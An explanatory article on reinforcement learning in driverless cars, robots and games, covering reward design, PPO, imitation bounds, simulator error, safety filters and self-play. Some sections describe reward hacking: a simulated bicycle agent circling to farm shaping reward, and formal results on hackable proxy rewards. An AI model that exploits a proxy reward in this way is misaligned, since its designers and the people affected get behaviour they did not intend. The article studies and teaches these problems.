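# Reinforcement learning in robots, driverless cars and games, and how it differs from language models

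## How an agent learns to act from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Researchers call the program the agent and everything it deals with the environment. The agent learns by trial and error, often over millions of attempts, because nobody tells it which action was right. Programs trained this way play Go and video games, keep legged robots upright, and do part of the work inside some driverless cars.

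A driverless car combines several learned components, which engineers train by different methods, with hand-written rules, maps and ordinary vehicle engineering. Evidence about one component, or about how it was trained, may therefore not apply to the whole car. A mathematical proof concerns a training algorithm, so it does not establish that a car is safe. A simulated drive usually tests one policy, which is the learned rule that picks the actions. Crash statistics from public roads concern a whole vehicle, together with the company that maintains it and decides where it runs, so good figures do not show that reinforcement learning works well.

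### A car approaching a junction

Suppose a car has to reach a junction without hitting anything, and every second it chooses one of three actions, which are to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The state is the complete description of the situation at that moment, including the position and speed of everyone nearby. The observation is the part of the state that the agent's sensors pick up. If a parked van hides a cyclist, the cyclist is part of the state but not the observation. OpenAI makes this distinction in *Part 1* of its online introduction to reinforcement learning, and warns that people in the field often write the symbol for the state even when the agent has only an observation.

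The reward function is the formula that scores each step. For this car, let it be:

- +10 for reaching the junction
- −100 for hitting anything
- −1 for every other second, so that standing still does not pay

The return is the sum of these rewards over one attempt, usually with later rewards counted for less. A number between 0 and 1, the discount factor, sets how much less. At 0.9, a reward one second away counts for 90% of its face value, and a reward two seconds away for 81%. OpenAI's justification is partly intuitive (money now is better than money later) and partly mathematical, since an endless sum of undiscounted rewards may never settle on a finite number. If the car brakes early, rolls up gently and arrives in the fourth second, its return is

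−1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × (−1) + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58.

The policy turns each observation into an action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A policy may always give the same action in the same situation, or it may give probabilities, such as 70% brake and 30% hold. The value function gives the expected return from a situation if the agent keeps following its policy. For the gentle approach, the value one second before arrival is 10. A second earlier it is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, a second before that 6.2, and at the start 4.58. Each value is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation.

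Suppose a faster policy reaches the junction in two seconds, for a return of 8. If the cyclist behind the van pulls out, the fast car hits them, and the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −91. If that happens on one approach in ten, the fast policy averages −1.9 and the gentle one is better. If it happens on one approach in a hundred, the fast policy averages about 7, and training will favour a car that hits a cyclist that often. The two policies break even at a collision rate of about 3.5%. To bring the break-even point down to one in a million, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 100 to about 3.8 million, and nothing in the method would show that 100 was too low.

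### The training loop

At first the network's parameters are often random, and the car lurches about. Training then repeats a cycle. The car makes a batch of attempts using the current policy, with some randomness in its actions so that it tries alternatives. The computer records each observation, action and reward, and calculates the returns. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly, making actions that led to better results than expected more probable and the others less probable. The car uses the updated policy for the next batch.

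The expected result comes from the value function. Suppose it estimates 3 for the starting position, and the car brakes and ends up with 4.58. Braking did better than the estimate by 1.58, so the algorithm makes braking more likely in that position and corrects the estimate. Many current methods do this by training two networks side by side, an "actor", which is the policy, and a "critic", which estimates values (Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe, 2025, *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*). Algorithms use different update formulas but share this cycle.

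Late rewards slow the cycle. The fast car's mistake was to accelerate in the first second, but it doesn't collide until the next, and the agent can't tell from a single bad return which action caused it. In a long task, such as assembling a part, a robot may make hundreds of movements before it receives any useful score. Designers often add small rewards along the way, say for each metre of progress, but each one also gives the agent another way to collect reward without doing the job.

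### Copying people instead

Imitation learning needs no reward function. Engineers record people driving and train a network to output what the driver did in each situation. Because the recording supplies a right answer for every moment, the network needs far less experience than trial and error requires, and it doesn't have to crash to learn.

A program that copies human driving runs into trouble when it drives by itself. If it drifts a little too close to the kerb, it is in a position that the careful human driver was never in, so the recordings hold no example to copy and its next error is likely to be larger. Tests on *NuPlan*, a benchmark for driving software, provide evidence of this. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), learned planners (programs that choose the car's path) did well when the test compared their choices with a human driver's, but struggled when their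 choices moved the car. A simple hand-written rule for following the vehicle ahead scored highest in that harder test, although the simulated traffic used a similar rule, which may have helped it.

Reinforcement learning gives the agent practice in the situations that its own mistakes create, but somebody has to write the reward function and find a place where the agent can make those mistakes. Developers often train a policy to copy people first and then use reward to improve it.

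### Why the practice happens in simulators

Ter and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning algorithms need millions of interactions before they produce a usable policy. On real machines this takes too long, wears out the hardware and is dangerous while the policy is still bad. A million four-second approaches to the junction would take a real car 46 days without a pause, and the car would often crash early in training. A simulator can run many copies of the car at once, and simulated collisions do no damage. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as a Google project in 2009, reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars travel millions of miles on the road each week, and that the software that reviews their driving also examines tens of billions of miles in simulation.

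A policy trained in simulation tends to perform worse on real hardware, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. Simulated friction, sensor noise and delays never quite match the real ones, and Ter and colleagues warn that even small errors can make a learned controller unstable. A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulator's physics and appearance during training so that the policy has to cope with a range of conditions, which they hope includes the real ones.

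A driving simulator also has to supply other road users. In a closed-loop simulation, they react to what the agent does. In an open-loop simulation, as Waymo defines it, they replay recorded movements and ignore the agent. Usage varies, however. In *NuPlan* (2021), "open-loop" means that a program scores the planned path but the car never follows it. If the car does follow the plan while the other vehicles replay their recorded paths, *NuPlan* calls the test "non-reactive closed-loop", although it is open-loop by Waymo's definition.

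Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how much it matters whether simulated traffic reacts to the car being tested. They rebuilt recorded street scenes as three-dimensional simulations and had four published planners drive through them, once among replayed vehicles and once among vehicles that brake when something blocks their way. With replayed traffic, 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision, and most of these were not the planner's fault. Typically the planner's car had slowed down, and a vehicle repeating its recorded motion hit it from behind. Reactive traffic cut the collisions that were not the planner's fault from 195 to 9 in 656 paired episodes. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, which could be chance, so there is only weak support for the paper's further claim that replay hides some of the planners' own errors. Li and colleagues also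 did not test whether their reactive traffic behaves like real traffic.

Replayed traffic can distort a reinforcement learning agent's training as well as its test score. The agent may receive the −100 penalty each time a replayed vehicle hits it from behind, and it can avoid that most easily by braking less. Planners trained by imitation can also have trouble when traffic changes from replayed to reactive. On NuPlan's scenarios, *CaRL* (2025) compared a policy trained by reward with several planners trained on recordings. The reward-trained policy scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic, while one strong imitation planner fell from 90 to 83. A planner made of hand-written rules beat both, scoring above 92 in each setting. All these scores come from one simulator, not from cars carrying passengers.

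### Language models, and robots built from them

Developers train a language model in two other ways before they apply reinforcement learning. They first pretrain a network on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, which is imitation learning. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes answers, an automatic check or a second model trained on human judgements scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The model can already write fluently when this stage begins, whereas a game-playing or walking agent often starts from random behaviour. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes reinforcement learning as the more complicated kind of training, because its designers must make so many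 choices about the environment and about what the agent observes and remembers.

Roboticists now borrow from this pipeline. A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. Developers can train such a model further until it outputs robot actions, such as arm movements, which makes it a vision-language-action model. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) treat these models as a leading example of the move towards end-to-end systems, in which one model maps sensor readings directly to actions. Developers may use human demonstrations, rewards or both in the final stage of training.

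### What a driverless car contains

Most robots are more modular. Gammelli and colleagues describe a network of components that run at different speeds and pass information to one another. A small drone might update its map twice a second, plan its path 10 times, detect objects 30 times and correct its flight 200 times. Engineers can use a policy trained by reinforcement learning for one of these components and build the others by conventional methods.

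Waymo's cars also use a mixture of methods. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one network combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A vision-language model handles rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, this model can prompt the car to take another route even if the lane beside the fire is clear, but it is too slow to control the car from moment to moment. A third component predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. A separate validation layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic law, and can reject it. Waymo uses reinforcement learning mainly in the simulator, where the driving model receives rewards and penalties. It gives no figure for how much of the final behaviour comes from this training and how much from recorded driving.

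Other companies, including Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, are developing single end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, Axios reported in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. He has long experience, but, as Axios notes, Waymo also gains if regulators adopt standards that favour the firm with the most road miles.

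Driving systems of any design work only under certain conditions. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls these conditions the operational design domain in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). They can include road types, weather, speeds, hours of the day and a bounded area. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. SAE also sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to who does the driving. At Level 2, a human supervises constantly. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain and handles its own failures, for example by pulling over, so the people inside are only passengers. A Level 4 car may still request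 advice from a remote human, such as whether the object in its lane is an empty bag that it can drive over. At Level 5, the system does all the driving without limits on where or when.

Manufacturers assign these levels themselves, based on what they designed the system to do, and SAE holds that no set of tests could settle the level conclusively. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even with a test driver behind the wheel, ready to intervene. A higher level also doesn't mean a harder problem. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but their task is far easier than driving on open roads in bad weather at Level 3.

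## What the theory of reward learning guarantees

Nearly every theorem about reinforcement learning concerns a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a task made up of states, actions, a reward function, a discount factor and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, and they must depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A driverless car approaching a junction fits this description if the state includes the cyclist hidden behind a van. A policy that receives only camera images doesn't meet this condition, because two scenes that look identical may have different futures.

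### The Bellman equation

In the junction example, each value was the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The Bellman equation states this relation in general. For an agent that always picks the best action, it reads

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where s is the current state, a the action, r the reward that follows, γ (gamma) the discount factor and s′ the next state. E stands for the average over everything that could happen next, weighted by its probability, and "max" picks out a′, the action with the highest value in s′. Q(s, a) is therefore the return to expect from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the process is finite and γ is below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies the equation. An agent that takes the highest-valued action in every state then earns the highest expected return that any policy can.

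Q-learning finds these values by trial and error. Suppose the current estimate for braking is 3, the car brakes and receives −1, and the best value in the next state is 6.2. This gives a new estimate of −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58, and the program moves its old estimate part of the way there, say to 3.16. If the program stores a separate number for every state and action, the estimates converge on the right values, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and makes its corrections smaller at a suitable rate. Driving involves far too many states for that, so programs estimate the values with a neural network instead, and the proof of convergence no longer applies. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that Q-learning in this form fails on many simple problems and is poorly understood.

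Even an exact solution is best only for the reward function the designer wrote, including any collision penalty that is too low.

### The policy gradient and PPO

Many current methods adjust the policy directly. They estimate the policy gradient, which is the direction in which a small change of the network's parameters raises the expected return fastest:

g = average of [ ∇ log π(a | s) × A ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in parameters that makes this action more probable. A is the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted. For the car that braked, the value function predicted 3 and the car ended up with 4.58, so the advantage was 1.58. The average is over a batch of recorded steps. Actions with large positive advantages gain the most probability, and actions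 with negative advantages lose probability.

If the advantages are accurate, a small enough step in this direction improves the policy, although repeated steps may end at a policy that is only better than its near neighbours. The formula does not give a safe step size. The batch also records what happened under the old policy, and it becomes a poor guide once the policy has changed much. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated updates on one batch often ruined the policy. Their remedy, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), maximises a clipped objective:

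L = average of [ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A ) ]

The ratio ρ (rho) is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c with the nearer end of the range, where c is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy braked with probability 0.5, and braking had an advantage of 1.58. Raising the probability to 0.6 makes ρ equal to 1.2 and lifts this term from 1.58 to 1.90. Above 0.6 the term stays at 1.90, so raising the probability further on the same evidence brings no gain. But if other updates have pushed the probability down to 0.3, the "min" selects the unclipped value, so raising the probability again still increases the term.

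Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, because on one task the unclipped version ended up far worse than random. PPO had the best average score over the whole of training in 30 of 49 Atari games. ACER, a rival method, had the best policy at the end of training in 28 games, compared with 19 for PPO.

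The case for PPO rests more on such experiments than on proof. PPO descends from trust region policy optimisation, whose theory shows that a certain penalised objective never exceeds the policy's real performance, so an update that raises the objective must also improve the policy. PPO's clipped objective is a lower bound only on the unclipped objective, so an update can increase it and still make the policy worse.

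### How copying errors add up

The errors of a policy that copies a human driver can compound only up to a limit. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. It applies to a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If the policy's action differs from the driver's with average probability ε on the states the driver visits, the policy's expected total cost exceeds the driver's by at most εT².

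A car that makes ten decisions a second for one minute has T = 600. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound on the expected loss is 0.001 × 600² = 360 steps, out of a possible 600. A car would reach this bound only in an extreme case. Because ε is an average over the whole minute, all the errors could fall on the first decision, which would then go wrong with probability 0.6. If nobody could recover from that mistake, all 600 steps would be lost, and the expected loss would be 0.6 × 600 = 360. If the errors were spread evenly over the minute and were still irreversible, the expected loss would be about 149 steps. For larger error rates, εT² can exceed T, but the loss cannot, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as the smaller of T and εT².

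Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) to slow this growth. The copy drives, and the expert labels each state the copy reaches with the right action. The program adds these corrections to the recordings and retrains the copy. If the final policy errs with probability ε on the states it visits itself, its extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the car loses at most 0.6 steps in the minute. If it has drifted towards the kerb and the expert needs a second to steer back, u is about 10 and the bound is 6. If one wrong action can put the car into a cyclist, u may be as large as 600, and the bound is 360 again. Correction therefore helps with recoverable mistakes, and it requires an expert who can label every situation the copy gets into.

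Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain copying can also achieve errors that grow in proportion to T. The result requires training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the copy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. The expert must also always act the same way in the same state, the copy must use one policy throughout, and the network must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. Without further assumptions, corrections by an expert cannot improve on this result in the worst case. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse relative to the expert.

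Steering and braking are continuous actions, however, and the worst case for these is much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the errors of a class of simple copying algorithms can grow exponentially with T, even with longer demonstrations. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the linear result does not carry over because it requires a match between copy and expert that is infeasible for continuous actions. That paper proposes having the policy output several actions at a time and recording demonstrations that include some exploration.

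### How simulator error affects predicted return

The simulation lemma limits how far a wrong simulator can distort a policy's score. Its premises are that the real and simulated tasks share the same states and actions, and that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Let e be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states, in any state and under any policy. If its rewards are exact, a policy's predicted return differs from the real one by at most

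γe / (1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this overstates the problem and replaced it with the smallest bound that always holds:

1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − e))

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the simulator is wrong by 0.1% per step, the old formula allows an error of 9.9 in the predicted return, and the new one allows 9.0. At 1% per step, the old formula allows an error of 99, which rules out almost nothing, while the new one allows about 50. These small errors accumulate, so after 100 steps at 1%, the simulator's forecast of where the car will be may overlap with the truth by as little as 37%. The old formula allows larger errors because its proof counts some of the lost probability more than once.

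The lemma compares one policy's score in two worlds. Training also chooses among policies, and the chosen policy's score in the simulator may be too high while a better policy's is too low. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from choosing in the simulator can reach twice the bound, or 18 points out of 100 at an error of 0.1%. The error e is also a maximum over all states. An engineer who compares the simulator with recorded drives measures its error only on those drives, and learns little about its error in situations that were never recorded, such as a skid or a fallen pedestrian.

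### Which added rewards are harmless

The small rewards that designers add for intermediate progress can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found which additions avoid this. The designer gives every state a number Φ (phi), called its potential, and adds to each step the reward

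F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding rewards of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Along any route, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel out, so the additions sum to a fixed amount that depends on where the agent started. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) uses the example of a row of states in which each move has a reward of −1. If every move towards the goal earns an extra 3, a step forward yields +2 and a step back yields −1, so the agent can gain 1 per round trip forever. If the additions instead come from potentials that rise by 3 per state towards the goal, the step back yields −4 and the round trip loses 2.

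Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward not based on potentials can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer who uses one has to know more about the environment to be sure it is harmless. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged.) According to the slides, potential-based rewards also keep near-optimal policies near-optimal, which is useful because training seldom finds the best one. But the theorem preserves the best policy under the original reward function, even if that policy is bad. If the original reward function favours driving too fast past parked vans, adding potential-based rewards will help the car learn to do so sooner.

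### When a proxy reward can be hacked

A reward function is usually a stand-in, or proxy, for what its designers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order from the true reward. The junction car's two penalties rank policies in opposite orders in this way. With a penalty of 100, a fast policy that crashes once in a hundred approaches scores higher than the gentle one, but with a penalty of 3.8 million it scores lower.

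Leaving something out of a reward function is sometimes safe. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom never reverses the owner's preferences, though it misses some of them. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which reverses the owner's preference.

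That robot has only eight policies to choose from. For any finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy exists, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected. If policies can instead vary their action probabilities freely in every state, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same score. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Outside these two cases, some small change in behaviour raises the return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. The same limit applies if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy.

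The proof assumes finitely many states and actions. It also does not strictly cover a neural network with fewer parameters than the task has states, because such a network cannot adjust its behaviour in each state independently. Skalse and colleagues show that the result holds for some restricted but infinite sets of policies and fails for others.

They concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, even though training would never find that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts a proxy as hackable only if optimising it gives a worse true result than the reference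 policy does. This test is more practical for a company that already has a working driving policy. But a theorem that a reward can be hacked does not predict how often hacking will occur in training, which has to be measured by experiment.

Simulators have the same weakness. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if policies can vary freely, any simulator that does not rank them exactly as reality does will rank some pair in reverse, except when all policies score the same. Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before large ones become possible. For the simulator that is wrong by 0.1% per step, with rewards between 0 and 1, the planning horizon 1 / (1 − γ) must stay below about 106 steps to rule out cases where one policy beats another by more than 10 points in the simulator but loses to it by more than 10 in reality. At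 ten decisions a second, that is under 11 seconds. If the tolerance is 1 point instead of 10, the limit is about three seconds.

### Constraints and safety filters

With a single reward function, the designer has to decide how many seconds of delay a collision is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps a separate account of costs and gives it a limit. In the form that Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use, the task is to

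maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

If a collision counts as 1 and the limit d is one in a million, the policy may crash on at most one drive in a million on average, however much time it would save by crashing more. A common algorithm penalizes collisions and keeps raising the penalty while the policy exceeds the limit. The computer therefore searches for the penalty of 3.8 million that the designer would otherwise have to guess. It still has to estimate the probability of a very rare event, and it does so in the simulator. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* that policies trained this way can still break their limits, especially early in training or in unfamiliar conditions.

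A safety filter checks every action just before the machine carries it out. Some filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. The filter accepts an action only if h will not fall faster than k × h per second, where k is a constant the engineer chooses. As the machine nears the edge, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero. If the policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the closest permitted one. The machine then stays safe whatever the policy proposes, if it starts in a safe state, the model of its motion is correct and a permitted action always exists. Waymo's onboard validation layer, which can reject a proposed path, has a broadly similar job.

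Braking distance shows how much depends on the model. A car travelling at speed v with maximum deceleration a stops in a distance of v² / (2a). At 20 m/s (72 km/h), this is 400 / 16 = 25 m if the car can brake at 8 m/s², but 400 / 10 = 40 m on a wet road that allows only 5 m/s².

Let h be the gap to a stationary obstacle minus the stopping distance, and let k be 1. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, a filter that assumes the car can brake at 8 m/s² requires no braking when the obstacle is 45 m away, 4 m/s² at 35 m and the full 8 m/s² at 25 m. This stops the car in time on a dry road. But on the wet road, a car still travelling at 20 m/s at 35 m will hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s even if it brakes as hard as the road allows, yet the filter calculates that it has 10 m to spare and requires only 4 m/s².

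The engineer could assume 5 m/s² everywhere, but the car would then brake earlier on dry roads. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the car would need 200 m to stop, and the filter would fail again. It would also fail if the sensors misjudged the gap, or if the brakes responded half a second late, which adds 10 m. Yan and colleagues use the same stopping-distance formula to decide which of up to 11 networks should control a simulated car, but they read the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator, so their tests leave out sensor error.

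### Staying safe while learning

Many constrained reinforcement learning methods satisfy their constraints only once training has finished. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a robot learning on real hardware can do damage at any point during training. Research on safe exploration aims to make the robot stay within its limits in every training episode, even without exact knowledge of how the machine behaves.

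Vignola and colleagues start from a rough model of the machine, a bound on how wrong that model is, and the assumption that at least one policy is safe for every machine within the bound. Their program draws many candidate models from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that keeps the cost below the limit by a margin in every candidate. It also requires the policy to visit states where the predictions are uncertain. The new data narrow the range of candidates, which may allow faster driving. Training stops when no safe policy would yield enough new information.

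Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy their agent runs stays within the limit on expected cost. After a finite number of episodes, the agent also finds a policy close to the best it could reach without passing through unsafe ones. Earlier methods had to find the worst case among all plausible models, which is generally intractable, and the shortcuts that made this practical gave up the guarantee. The new method needs only a finite sample of models. It also lets the agent pursue reward from the start, as long as it is learning enough. ActSafe, a method from 2025, explores for a while before pursuing reward, and a 2026 method by Wendl and colleagues adds a bonus for uncertainty that needs careful tuning.

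In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the method stayed within its limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model did not. The team then tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres, after initial training on recorded drives. Over three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and kept its collision cost within the limit. The proof does not cover this result because the car used a set of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process. In practice, the team also uses far fewer sampled models than the proof requires.

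The limit still applies to the average cost of an episode, so a single drive can exceed it, and someone has to return the car to the start after each episode. The engineer no longer needs an exact model but must know a bound on its error. Like the others, this guarantee depends on the model and scoring it assumes. If the error bound comes from dry tarmac, the proof does not cover a wet road, and if the cost function counts only collisions, it ignores near misses.

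## Self-play experiments in games

The rules of a board game fix what each move does and who has won, so the model and scoring that such guarantees assume can be exact. An agent can also practise board games without people through self-play, in which it plays against copies of itself.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes how AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Experts had expected a program to need about ten more years to reach that level. AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong human players and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games.

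### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described the program in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). They gave it the rules and a neural network with random parameters. The network takes in a board position, along with the few positions before it, and produces two outputs:

- p, a probability for each possible move
- v, a forecast of the result for the player about to move, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win)

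One network therefore serves as both the policy and the value function.

Before each move, the program looks ahead by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which starts from the current position and follows a line of moves into the future. At every position along the line, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

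Here Q(s, a) is the average forecast from earlier simulations that played move a in position s, and P(s, a) is the probability that the network assigned to that move. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves with high average forecasts, while the second favours moves that the network rated as probable but the search has rarely tried.

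Suppose c is 1 and the search has passed through a position 100 times. Move A has an average of 0.2, a probability of 0.5 and 60 visits, so it scores 0.2 + 5/61 = 0.28. Move B has an average of 0.1 and a probability of 0.3, but only 10 visits, so it scores 0.1 + 3/11 = 0.37 and the search tries it next. If B keeps averaging 0.1, its score drops below A's after six more visits.

When a simulation reaches a position that the search has not seen, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the forecast v to update the averages along the path that led there. After 1,600 simulations, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks each move at random with these probabilities, to add variety. After that, it plays the most visited move.

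Each position in a finished game becomes a training example. It consists of the position, the share of visits t(a) that each move received, and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − sum over all moves of t(a) × log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 0.3 and forecast 0.2, the search spent 900 of its 1,600 visits on that move, and the player won. Training raises the probability towards 0.56 and the forecast towards 1. The network thus learns to guess immediately what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. A better network makes the next search better, and that search provides better targets. The scheme resembles DAgger, with the tree search in place of the human expert.

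In each round of AlphaGo Zero's training, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, and a new network was trained on the latest 500,000 games. The new network replaced the current one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 straight online games against professionals.

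Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games played by human professionals. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but lost to that network once the self-taught one had trained for a day. Searching ahead during games still made the program much stronger. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, the larger self-taught version scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network just played its most probable move.

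AlphaZero (2018) applied almost the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and dropped the 55% test. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game chess match with Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional programs.

### Why self-play suits contests between two players

Go, chess and shogi are two-player zero-sum games, which means that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected result when the first player uses policy x and the second uses policy y. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in every finite game of this kind

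max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ]

The left side is the best result that the first player can guarantee against any opponent, even one who knows the first player's policy. The right side is the lowest result that the second player can limit the first player to. Because the two are equal, each player has a policy that secures this value against anyone. A pair of such policies is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. If each player plays both roles equally often, an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average against every opponent. An agent that finds one by self-play needs no data about people, because the guarantee holds whatever they do. However, it may beat a weak player by less than an agent that targets that player's mistakes would.

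Self-play does not always reach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns the best reply to its latest copy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back. Each version always beats the last, but the agent gets no better. The average over a full cycle, which plays each move one third of the time, is the equilibrium. This is an instance of a general theorem. Suppose neither player could have gained more than ε per round by sticking to a single policy throughout. If both then play the average of their own past policies, neither can gain more than 2ε per round by switching to another policy.

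In Go both players see the whole board, so a perfect player never has to act unpredictably. In a game with hidden information, the best policy usually has to randomize its actions, as a poker player must bluff sometimes but not always. Cycling is a greater danger in these games. The theorems also assume exact policies, while a neural network only approximates one. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) reports that people have found positions that easily beat Go programs trained by self-play but would lose against relative newcomers.

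### Dota 2, StarCraft II and Gran Turismo

Between 2018 and 2021, three projects applied self-play to video games, and each added a good deal of human design. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map they can only partly see. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, in which copies of one network controlled all five characters on a team and made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. OpenAI trained it for ten months with PPO, the clipped policy-gradient method. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions, because playing past versions makes an agent less likely to forget how to beat an old strategy.

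A game of Dota 2 involved 20,000 decisions, and a reward for winning came too late to guide them, so OpenAI Five's designers added rewards for progress such as gold and experience. They subtracted the other team's rewards to keep the game zero-sum. They also gradually raised a setting called "team spirit", which controlled how much each character shared its rewards with its teammates. These additions were not potential-based, so the theory did not guarantee that they left the best strategy unchanged. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. All these games used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of its 117 characters.

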